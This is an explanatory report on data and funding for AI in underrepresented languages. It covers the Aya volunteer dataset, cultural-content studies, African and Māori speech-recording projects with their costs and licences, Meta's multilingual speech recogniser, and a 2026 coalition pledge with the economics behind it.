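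BYOL's experiments suggest that this is a sensible use of the money, since ordinary Chichewa text improved the model far more than GPT-5's rewriting or machine translation did. Books and news archives could also cover subjects that translated American web pages leave out. If the licences allow any company to train on the text, future versions of Gemma or Claude may write better Chichewa without any adaptation. Malawian publishers would then have improved a foreign company's product, and the terms they agree to now will determine whether they earn anything from it.

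## The Aya dataset and the supply of cultural knowledge

Much of the Chichewa text that Microsoft's models trained on was translated from English educational web pages. A model can learn correct Chichewa from such text without learning what guests bring to a Malawian wedding. Some researchers conclude that cultural knowledge needs its own data, because models won't learn it just by getting larger. One of the biggest attempts to collect such data is Aya, a volunteer project of Cohere's research lab. The lab also built Aya 23, the model that Hooker compares with BLOOM.

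### How volunteers wrote the dataset

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lab collected requests paired with good answers, which are used to teach a model to follow instructions. Anyone fluent in a language could register, and 2,997 people in 119 countries did. Six regional coordinators and 84 volunteer "language ambassadors" recruited them, mostly through social media and a chat server.

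Contributors could write a new pair, improve an existing one (often a machine translation) or rate other people's work. The guidelines encouraged contributors to write new pairs about their own culture, literature, history and region. Other speakers of the language reviewed each person's contributions. Halfway through the project, the organisers added a score that rewarded quality as well as quantity.

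The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of which the researchers class as low-resource. Contributors wrote 138,844 of these from scratch and produced the rest by editing. Reviewers approved about 81% of the new pairs they rated, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older multilingual collection.

The contributions were uneven. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the pairs. One person wrote or edited everything in Sindhi, and another did so in Zulu, so a model that learns from the Zulu examples is learning one person's idea of a good answer.

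The lab also released a much larger collection of 513 million examples, made by machine translation and by fitting older datasets into templates. When professionals checked 200 machine-translated prompts in each of six languages, they changed between 41% (Arabic) and 87% (Russian) of them.

*Aya Model* (2024) reports that the lab trained an open model on 199,500 of the volunteers' pairs. The lab had to leave out Wolof, which volunteers had contributed even though it wasn't on the original list of languages. The Wolof pairs are in the public dataset.

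### Measuring how much of a dataset is cultural

Cohere's lab returned to the subject in June 2026 with *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a Cohere model to label 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by cultural content, subject, task and place, and a separate program to identify the language. An example could count as cultural if it involved knowledge, social behaviour, preferences or stereotypes, or if it only mentioned things such as food and holidays.

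| Dataset | What it contains | Share labelled cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for a model's first training | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Examples of following instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings of better and worse answers | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Examples of reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya (new pairs only) | Examples of following instructions | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI models | 23.9% |

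Sahu and colleagues report that the share of cultural content shrinks from one stage of training to the next. One reason is that later stages concentrate on mathematics and programming, but even without those two subjects, cultural content would make up only about 21% of Dolci Instruct.

The comparison probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers labelled whole documents in the web text but only the user's request in the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. They also sampled the web text fairly evenly across languages other than English. The decline isn't steady, because models usually train on Dolci Instruct before UltraFeedback, yet UltraFeedback has the higher share.

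The labels are rough. About 95% of all translation requests count as cultural, including one to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. When three people labelled the same examples, their agreement on the cultural label ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly agreed much more on which place an example was about.

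The study also found that as a dataset covered more languages, the share of cultural examples soon stopped rising, but the number of places they described kept growing. The second result matters more for a Yoruba speaker. If Yoruba text has about the same share of cultural examples as English text, adding it will leave the overall share unchanged, but the training data will include more about Nigeria. Translating mathematics problems into Yoruba would add Yoruba text but no information about Nigeria.

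Even within a language, some places get far more attention than others. Of the Spanish-language cultural web text with an identifiable location, 31.5% is about Spain and 13.5% is about Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Aya's high share of cultural content shows that a project can collect such material by asking for it, though the guidelines more or less guaranteed that result.

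Sahu and colleagues then tried to improve a 3.35-billion-parameter model by training it further on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset. Its score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5.0 on mathematics. The training examples were largely translations of English requests, so they may have contained little new information about other cultures.

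Labels worked better than filtering. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the whole dataset and labeled the examples by culture, place and subject. This raised the social norms score by 8.0 points compared with training on the same data without labels, but the everyday cultural knowledge score fell by 1.0. The labels apparently helped the model use what it had already learned, but they couldn't supply missing facts.

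### Whether language skill brings local opinions

Knowing facts about a culture is different from reflecting its members' opinions. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) measured how well models reflect those opinions, which they call cultural alignment, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on topics such as work, family and religion. Another model counted how many of the imagined people were in favour, and the researchers compared the results with real answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

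A score of 1 would mean that the model ranked the topics by popularity exactly as the public did, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. The best scores were around 0.4.

This study found an inconsistent relationship between language ability and cultural alignment, though Sahu and colleagues cite it as finding no correlation. Among Google's Gemma models (2 to 27 billion parameters), those with better language skills were also better aligned in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, alignment improved with language ability in English and worsened in Dutch, with no clear trend in Danish or Portuguese.

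The Gemma models are a better test of size than the OpenAI models, which also differed in how OpenAI trained them after the first stage. The Gemma test is also imperfect, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one. In both families, how consistently a model answered the same repeated question predicted its alignment better than its language ability did. Some of the apparent cultural failure may therefore be random variation.

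The study also tested for a bias towards American opinions. Five of the six models had one in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. All four languages have plenty of text, so the results are weak evidence about Yoruba or Chichewa. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Google's cheaper mixture of methods

Asking people to write everything is slow. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues at Google (2025) combined three faster sources to list items such as dishes, festivals and landmarks from 29 countries. They first extracted entries from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more items for each country and topic.

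To save money, people checked only the 30% of Gemini's suggestions that were least popular in web searches, on the theory that Gemini was most likely to have invented the obscure ones. In a full list of 300, 210 would go unchecked. Three annotators from the country judged each checked item, and one approval was enough to keep it. This rule protects regional customs that two of the three might not know, but lets more errors through.

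The third source was people in nine countries, including Ghana, India and Indonesia, who contributed items on food, clothing and holidays. They added about 200 items per topic that the other methods had missed. Gemini can suggest only what it learned in training, so these contributions are the most likely to fill its gaps.

The mixture still favours well-documented things, with landmarks and historical events making up about 90% of the data. The researchers also assigned one language to each country, which they admit fails for places such as India or Nigeria. A list of names is also less informative than Aya's answers, since it includes the name of a dish but not when people eat it. Google paid the annotators and contributors but has not said how much.

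The researchers used the lists to check which countries appeared when people asked two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, open questions such as what dishes to recommend to a chef. The United States appeared far more than most other countries. That could reflect a lack of knowledge about other places or just a tendency to mention the United States first.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests that models' default behaviour is part of the problem. It found that models can often work out a user's background from clues but don't always use it in the answer. The gap was smaller in larger Qwen and Gemma models. Without clues, models gave prices in dollars and most often declined to guess the user's country. When they did guess, they leaned towards the United States.

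### Do larger models know more about culture?

The argument for dedicated cultural data depends heavily on what datasets contain, but a large model may learn a good deal from rare mentions. Several tests from 2026 compare models of different sizes, and most find that larger models do better.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how appropriate models' answers were to culturally sensitive questions in Arabic. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 rose from 1.98 with 0.8 billion parameters to 3.59 with 9 billion, but only to 3.77 with 27 billion. The largest Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, scored 3.86, the same as Fanar 2.0, which was built for Arabic.

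Size may help partly because small models can't use the cultural knowledge they have. In *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about social norms, Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters did hardly any better when they had knowledge of the relevant norm, while larger ones did improve. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that models can have better access to cultural knowledge in the local language than in English, but that weak general skill in the language often hides this advantage, which tended to grow with model size.

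*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested factual knowledge more directly. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages, each with one short answer. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 67.9% right, and the next best, GPT-5.5, got 55.1%. These scores are lower than the models would get on typical questions, because the researchers reviewed and sometimes replaced questions that were easy for existing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, which may have favoured its own answers.

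Two pairs of ByteDance models give a rough idea of how much difference model size makes. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, employs some of the researchers. It doesn't publish the models' sizes, but the Pro versions are presumably larger. Each score combines the share of all questions a model got right with its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| Language | Seed 2.1 Turbo | Seed 2.1 Pro | Doubao 2.0 Lite | Doubao 2.0 Pro |
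|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.3 | 57.8 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 48.7 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 55.7 |
| Korean | 32.0 | 45.2 | 28.7 | 34.0 |
| Malay | 27.4 | 40.3 | 27.2 | 33.4 |
| Thai | 26.3 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 30.9 |

In the Seed pair, the Pro model gained much more in Thai, Korean and Malay than in English or Chinese, as Hooker's argument about rare patterns predicts. In the Doubao pair, Chinese gained most and Thai got worse. If the Pro models are larger, size alone can't explain both results, so the training data probably differed too.

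A small experiment in French compares the benefits of specialised data and model size. CroissantLLM, which trained heavily on French, answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly, while a general Qwen model of the same size answered three. Specialised data helped, though with so few questions the size of the benefit is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a very large general model, scored about 80 on the same questions, far better than the small French model.

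Giving models more compute to answer questions was less effective. Chen and colleagues had models answer each question up to 32 times. Some models found the right answer occasionally but not reliably, and a user who asks once can't tell whether the answer is right. Web search raised two models' scores by 4 or 5 points and didn't help DeepSeek V3.2. *CultureScope* (2025), a study of Spanish and Chinese culture, likewise found that longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge.

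*MSQA* covers 11 languages, none of them African, and omits Arabic and Hindi. The most relevant evidence for underrepresented languages comes from *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), which tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters on proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. A model reads a short story and must pick the proverb that fits. For a story about a teacher who checks exam papers twice for typing errors, the right Japanese proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing."

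Larger models did clearly better in Arabic and Japanese but hardly any better in Amharic. That fits the ATLAS formula, in which a larger model can't make up for a shortage of text. But the test is weaker in Amharic. A language model wrote the stories, and automatic checks flagged 35% of the Amharic stories, compared with 4% of the Arabic and 1% of the Japanese. The models tested are also from 2024 and 2025, and far smaller than the ones that now do well in Yoruba on Anthropic's tests.

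So not every kind of cultural knowledge requires dedicated data. Scaling seems to help with cultures that people have written about at length, in any language. But many speakers of underrepresented languages have customs that nobody has written down. Scaling can't help with these, so someone has to ask people about them.

### What the volunteers' work would have cost

The Aya volunteers received points, a place on a public leaderboard, and certificates and project clothing after 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions. Cohere paid C$30 an hour to the professionals who corrected its translated test questions. At that rate, the volunteers' work would have cost about C$610,000, or roughly US$440,000, if each of the 204,114 pairs took six minutes. The estimate would double at 12 minutes a pair, and it leaves out reviewing, recruiting and the contributions that didn't make it into the dataset.

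An average language, with about 3,100 pairs, would cost C$9,400, more than ten times the computing bill for adapting a 12-billion-parameter model to Chichewa. A project could spend less by paying local wages, but comparing cheap data with expensive compute is misleading if volunteers' time is counted as free. At six minutes per pair, a volunteer would have worked 50 hours to earn the first reward.

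Some volunteers didn't even receive gifts. The organisers couldn't ship them to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost US$294.

Volunteering also limits who contributes. More than two-thirds of the registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. On average, contributors were active for only five days. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started well and then withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. A paid project could also lose contributors to a war, but it could budget for replacements and set a minimum number of contributors per language.

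Most volunteers seem to have joined for the sake of their language. The Telugu ambassador made sure the dataset included Sathakam, a traditional form of poetry that existing chatbots barely understood. The Malagasy ambassador planned events where programmers would use the data to build speech tools for people who can't read. Nearly half of the paper's authors list as their affiliation Cohere's open research community, which anyone could join.

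Such projects don't need Cohere's permission, because the open licence lets anyone use and change the data and sell products based on it. A Malagasy start-up has the same rights as Google, but a large company can do more with them, and it owes the volunteers nothing if their examples improve a product it sells. Google, by contrast, paid its own contributors but published only a sample of the collection, so their communities can't build on most of it.

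## Recording speech in African languages and in Māori

People can record customs that nobody has written down and languages that they seldom write. A speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, learns mainly from recordings paired with accurate transcripts. The web has few of these for most African languages or for Māori, so two projects asked speakers to record themselves. African Next Voices, a network of African universities and companies, paid thousands of people and gave the recordings away. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, collected recordings through a competition and kept control of them.

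The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

A word error rate of 10% means about one mistake in every ten words. The character error rate is the same calculation with letters instead of words. It is usually much lower, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

### What African Next Voices recorded

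Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) gives the total as 9,000 hours in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Papers by the Kenyan and South African teams account for about two-thirds of this. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,005 hours in five Kenyan languages, and *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) lists about 3,000 hours in seven South African ones. The total is plausible if Nigeria supplied another 3,000 hours in six languages. A team in Mali also recorded 612 hours of Bambara, but the version prepared for training has only about 423, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025).

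In Kenya, local organisers recruited 4,677 speakers, who recorded themselves with a phone app. About three-quarters of the speech is spontaneous, and the rest is sentences read aloud. For the spontaneous recordings, speakers answered a question or described a picture for up to 90 seconds, with the pauses, dialect words and borrowings from English that a recogniser would have to handle in real use. When the paper appeared, native speakers had transcribed all of the spontaneous recordings in Somali and Maasai, but only 60% of those in Dholuo.

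The Kenyan team set aside 40% of the material for farming and food because it expected farmers to be important users. But 64% of the speakers had been to college or university, few were over 50, and the app didn't work reliably on older, cheaper phones. A recogniser trained on these recordings may transcribe a student talking about maize more accurately than an elderly farmer.

### What an hour of speech costs

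The Gates Foundation provided most of the money for African Next Voices and Meta provided some, according to The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates grant at $2.2 million, which is about $244 for each of the 9,000 hours, or $122,000 per language. The full cost must be higher, because these figures leave out Meta's contribution.

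Wanzare and colleagues report what the Kenyan team paid people. Speakers received 2,000 shillings, about $16, for each hour of recordings that passed the checks. The table applies the main rates to the Kenyan recordings, as if the team had transcribed and checked all the spontaneous speech.

| Work | Rate per hour | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | $16 | 3,005 | $48,000 |
| Transcribing | $38 | 2,336 | $89,000 |
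| Checking transcripts | $27 | 2,336 | $63,000 |
| Total | | | $200,000 |

The table is based on the assumption that the rates are per hour of audio. That seems likely for transcription, since $38 for an hour's work would be many times an ordinary Kenyan wage. If checkers were paid by the working hour, their share could be larger or smaller.

On these assumptions, the three kinds of work cost about $67 per recorded hour, a little over a quarter of the $244. The speakers' share was about 7%. Much of the rest presumably paid for staff, travel, recruitment, the app and more than 10,000 questions and pictures to get people talking.

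Transcribing and checking an hour of spontaneous speech cost four times as much as recording it, so the number of hours in a collection is a poor measure of its cost or usefulness. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, but only about 1,250 hours have transcripts for training a speech recogniser.

Testing and development cost extra. The Gates Foundation gave Makerere University in Uganda $249,400 to test African speech recognisers (Gates Foundation grant page, *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences*, 2024). It also committed almost $5 million to the Masakhane Research Foundation, an African research organisation, for language models and tools (Gates Foundation, *Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025). The Masakhane commitment is more than twice the reported grant for recording.

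None of these figures covers the cost of keeping a service running. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes a Māori voice model that depends on a New Zealand company for one year of free hosting and computing power.

### How much each extra hour helps

Marivate and colleagues used the South African recordings to train Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser. Without this training, Whisper had a word error rate of 223% in Setswana, because it added words that nobody had said. Training reduced the rate to 13%. In another experiment, the researchers varied the amount of speech in each language. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

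| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 39.6 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Zulu | 31.7 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Tsonga | 24.6 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Venda | 17.6 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average of all seven languages | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.9 |

Going from 50 to 150 hours of recordings lowered the average error rate by about seven percentage points, but the next 100 hours lowered it by less than two. At $244 an hour, each step would cost about $24,400. Even the first step may look more valuable than it was, because the models went through their recordings only once, so models with more hours also trained for longer.

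The project recorded about 500 hours in most of its languages. These results suggest that recording 150 hours each in more languages would have been a better use of resources, at least for building a first recogniser. The same 9,000 hours would have covered 60 languages, although every new language needs its own organisers and transcribers. The Tsonga recogniser was still improving quickly at 250 hours, so the best stopping point differs between languages.

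The kind of speech also made a large difference. A model trained on an older South African collection, in which people read sentences aloud, had an error rate of 14% on similar recordings and 71% on the new ones. A model trained on the new recordings had error rates of 24% on them and 29% on the old ones. The older collection was cheaper to prepare because the sentences served as transcripts, but the model trained on it handled ordinary conversation poorly.

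### How Te Hiku Media built a Māori recogniser

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and has an archive dating to 1990. In 2016 it began interviewing native speakers in their 90s and wanted to show learners a transcript of each interview. Few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe the interviews, but many learners could read it aloud. So the station wrote sentences first and asked people to record them, as the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) recounts.

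The station contacted Māori community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours. The prize works out at $16 per hour of speech, the same as the Kenyan rate, but only the winners received money. Many people took part because the station promised they would still own their recordings.

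The station used these recordings to adapt an open model from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Its first recogniser had a word error rate of 14%, according to a talk abstract on talks.cam, and the station used it to transcribe its archive faster. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written by the station's staff, reports that the error rate later fell from 27% to 10% after the station increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and changed the model's design. The 27% is higher than the 14% in the talk, so the two tests probably differed. Telkom University gives more recent accuracy figures of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

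A lower error rate wasn't always enough for the station to release a new version. Native speakers in its region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen). Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but one new version with a better overall score turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. Leoni and colleagues suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as an "h".

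The station held the version back until it added about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. A developer who looked only at the average score would have released a recogniser that failed the station's own listeners. Finding the mistake took two or three language specialists who knew the local accent, and no cost per hour of recording includes their salaries.

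Public money paid for much of this work. New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund supported the recording campaign, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports that the government later awarded the station $13 million for a platform of language tools. This grant is far more than African Next Voices spent per language, but it also covered software development, New Zealand English and several Pacific languages.

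Some of those languages can benefit from the Māori recordings. A researcher from the Cook Islands, whose language is related to Māori, started from the Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new speech.

### Whether a very large model can do without new recordings

In November 2025, Meta released a family of speech recognisers that covers more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained them in two stages. It first used 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, hiding short stretches of sound and training the models to pick the right one for each gap from about a hundred alternatives. It then trained the models to transcribe speech, using at least 120,000 hours of recordings with transcripts.

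Accuracy depended heavily on how much transcribed speech a language had. These are the results for the largest model:

| Transcribed speech in training | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages with a rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 36% |

A model with a character error rate below 10% can still get many words wrong. In the South African experiments, the Ndebele model trained on 50 hours got 9.7% of characters and 30% of words wrong. The good results in the middle group may also be due in large part to the test material. For more than a thousand languages, Meta relied on an earlier collection that consists largely of clear readings of religious texts. One version of the model had a character error rate of 2.9% on that collection and 20.3% on Meta's new recordings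 of spontaneous speech, which are mostly in other languages.

Meta needed those new recordings even though it had an enormous amount of other audio. It paid for 3,350 hours in 348 languages, about ten hours per language, and hired local organisations to find speakers. It also trained the models on 7,200 hours from African Next Voices and about 2,000 hours from other projects it supported.

To measure the effect of the new speech, Keren and colleagues trained the largest model with and without most of it. In languages that had no other transcribed speech, the new recordings cut the character error rate from 47.0% to 22.6%. In 13 languages that already had some, the rate fell from 39.5% to 11.5%, probably because the older recordings were so unlike everyday speech.

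Making the model larger helped less. On the new recordings, a model with 6.5 billion parameters had a character error rate of 20.8%, compared with 26.4% for one with 0.3 billion. Twenty times as many parameters removed about a fifth of the errors, while around ten hours of speech per language had removed half. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different models and tests, but it agrees with the ATLAS results for text.

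Size was also a poor predictor of accuracy when the researchers compared their models with Whisper. Across 81 languages, Meta's smallest model made about half as many character errors as the largest Whisper model, which has five times as many parameters. Whisper was better in eight widely spoken European languages, for which it had plenty of training data.

One of Meta's models can also attempt to transcribe a language it never trained on. During training, it received several transcribed recordings in a language and had to transcribe another, which taught it to work out a language's spelling from examples. The researchers tested it on 32 languages left out of the training data, giving it ten examples in each. It got 14.4% of characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples.

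That is too inaccurate for a patient's medical notes. The average may also overstate how well the method works, because some of the missing languages, such as German, have close relatives in the training data. But a rough transcript could still be useful if correcting it is faster than typing everything, since transcription was the largest of the Kenyan payments above.

Further training on a few hours of speech worked better than examples alone. The researchers chose 11 languages with five to ten hours of speech each and trained a separate copy of the smallest model for each. In Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, the character error rate fell from 19.2% to 5.5%. In Eloyi, a Nigerian language, it fell only from 33.5% to 32.5%. In six of the 11 languages, the small specialised model beat Meta's largest general one.

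This took an hour on 32 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. African Next Voices spent more than twice that to record one hour of speech. Scale can reduce the speech needed for a basic recogniser from hundreds of hours to perhaps ten, but somebody still has to record and transcribe them. The community also needs some extra recordings to test the recogniser.

### Who should control the recordings

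The Kenyan and South African teams released their recordings under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone use them for any purpose, including commercial products, as long as they credit the creators. A start-up in Nairobi can build a Kikuyu voice service without negotiating with a university or paying a fee. Meta, which had helped fund the project, used the recordings to train models that it gave away. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use the models to transcribe Hausa in community clinics.

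As with the Aya dataset, companies that paid nothing can profit from the recordings without owing the speakers anything. Both teams published statements against harmful uses, such as surveillance in Kenya and voice cloning in South Africa. The statements may have little legal force, because the licence allows any use.

Marivate and colleagues chose the open licence but worry that it gives communities too little control. They point to two alternatives from Africa. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere. The Esethu licence puts licensing income into new data and local jobs. Either could make foreign companies help fund the collection of recordings, if they want the recordings enough to pay.

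Te Hiku Media objects to open data partly because New Zealand schools once beat children for speaking Māori. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the station, fears that outside companies will use Māori recordings to "sell it back to us as a service". The station's *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, also argues that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from free data and tools, so opening everything would mainly help people who are already better off.

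The station therefore lets outside developers use its recogniser over the internet without handing over the recordings. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licence for this service forbids using it for surveillance, for tracking or to build collections of Māori text or speech. Organisations that want the recordings themselves have to respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to Māori people. In 2022 no other organisation had used that licence, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it.

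Restricting one archive doesn't keep a language out of other companies' models. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Whisper trained on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. The station's staff responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage Willison (2023) quotes, they ask who gave the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to release a model built from it.

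A closed archive is a bigger risk for a language with almost no recordings online. If its only substantial collection is closed, general models may not learn the language at all, and its speakers may have to use English or another widely spoken language with their phones. Even Te Hiku Media accepts that it will need to work with large technology companies to get Māori into the voice assistants on ordinary phones.

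Open models make the choice less stark, because a community can download one of Meta's recognisers and train it further on its own computers without sharing its recordings. But models that need less data also weaken the community's bargaining position. A company that needs only ten hours of a language can probably pay other speakers to record them, as Meta did in hundreds of languages. An archive of thousands of hours, with reliable transcripts and regional accents, is much harder to replace.

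Maseno University's *Common Voice* describes a pilot in which Dholuo speakers are trying out a licence that would give them more say. Maseno also led the Kenyan recording project, which has already released 723 hours of Dholuo under the open licence. Creative Commons licences can't be revoked, so stricter terms could protect only recordings the community hasn't yet released.

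## The September 2026 pledge to serve 3.4 billion people in their own languages

African Next Voices, Te Hiku Media and Meta each found their own money and chose their own languages. On 21 September 2026, 60 signatories promised to coordinate such work. Their joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal that by 2031 an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages should be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice".

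The Gates Foundation convened the group and listed its members in a press release, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the World Bank, Senegal's telecommunications ministry and the British foreign ministry. Masakhane and AI4Bharat, a research group that builds language technology for India, also signed. Meta and Cohere did not sign initially, although Meta's speech recognisers and Cohere's Aya dataset already cover many of the languages concerned. No Chinese developer signed either. The list includes OpenAI's nonprofit foundation but not the company that trains OpenAI's models.

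### What the signatories promised

The signatories plan to build shared datasets under open licences and to publish tests that measure progress. They also want to turn the data into models and applications that small developers can use, while protecting privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's control over data about itself).

Open licences can conflict with data sovereignty, which is why Te Hiku Media keeps control of its Māori recordings. The signatories call for both open data and local ownership, without explaining which should take priority. They also call for openness only for "non-proprietary data", so a company can sign without releasing any of the text or speech it already holds.

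The statement contains no budget, no interim targets and no list of languages. A signatory that contributes nothing faces no penalty. The group gave itself the coming year to work out its structure and governance. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, told the Associated Press that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact, warned on the day of the announcement that scale "only matters if it's matched by follow-through" (CODI, 2026).

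Companies have made similar promises before. UN DESA's *Mind your language* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in September 2024 that the company was working toward 1,000 of the world's most spoken languages. He gave no target date in that statement, and neither he nor the new coalition defined what counts as supporting a language.

Without a definition of "serve", nobody will be able to tell in 2031 whether the signatories kept their promise. By a loose standard, they have already succeeded in Yoruba, since the best version of Claude answers multiple-choice questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English. A stricter standard would require the model to understand a farmer's spoken Yoruba and reply aloud without serious mistakes. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told the Associated Press that the company's products still "lag in many African languages in particular".

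The goal also counts people instead of languages. Four million speakers are about 0.1% of 3.4 billion, so the coalition could ignore dozens of languages of that size and still report that it had nearly met its goal.

The cost of a first round of data collection is probably not the main obstacle. The Gates Foundation's grant for African Next Voices works out to about $122,000 per language. At that price, collecting speech in 1,000 languages would cost $122 million, or about $24 million a year until 2031. Turning the recordings into usable services would cost more. A week before the pledge, the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). That money isn't set aside for languages, though some of the tools will need language data.

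### Why companies underfund small languages

Collecting data in a language costs the same whether a thousand people or ten million later use the model. A company's return depends on how many people speak the language, how much they can spend, and how many of them wouldn't have used the product in English or French.

In this invented example, two languages each need $1 million worth of data. The profits are what a company earns from new users before paying for the data.

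| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 40 million | 4 million |
| New users if the model works well | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Profit per new user per year | $2 | $0.50 |
| Profit over three years | $12 million | $300,000 |
| Cost of the data | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net result if one company keeps the data and all the users | +$11 million | −$700,000 |
| Net result if it shares the data and four companies split the users | +$2 million | −$925,000 |

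A company would pay to support Language A and ignore Language B. Language B has a tenth as many speakers but brings in only a fortieth as much, because its speakers are also poorer. If Language B also has a high token premium, each user costs more to serve and the profit shrinks further.

Yet the data for Language B could easily be worth its cost. Suppose each of the 200,000 users gets $3 a year of benefit beyond what they pay, perhaps by avoiding a wasted trip to a clinic. Over three years, that is $1.8 million. With the company's $300,000, the total benefit is more than twice the cost of the data, but most of it goes to users, and the company can't charge them for it.

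Opening the data makes the problem worse. Open language data is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the provider can't stop anyone from using it. The last row of the table shows what happens when a company pays for data and shares it with three rivals. The company would still profit from Language A, but each rival would earn $3 million without paying anything, so every company has a reason to wait for another to go first. In Language B, all four companies together would earn only $300,000, so splitting the bill wouldn't solve the problem.

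A funder could make up the difference. A $700,000 grant would persuade a company to collect the Language B data if it could keep the data to itself. If the funder insists on an open licence, the grant has to rise to $925,000. The extra $225,000 is probably good value, since three other companies and any local university or start-up could then use the data too. In Language A, a grant may only replace money that a company would have spent anyway.

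Spending on Language A reaches ten times as many speakers per dollar, so a goal that counts people gives the coalition an incentive to favour the languages companies are most likely to fund on their own. Google is already funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. India has hundreds of millions of potential customers, so Google has a commercial reason as well as a charitable one.

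A language with many speakers doesn't always attract much investment, though. Roy and Roy (2026) report in *Structural Silence* that Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers but makes up less than 0.5% of web content. They attribute this shortage to decades of investment decisions and argue that treating it as a purely technical problem hides its causes.

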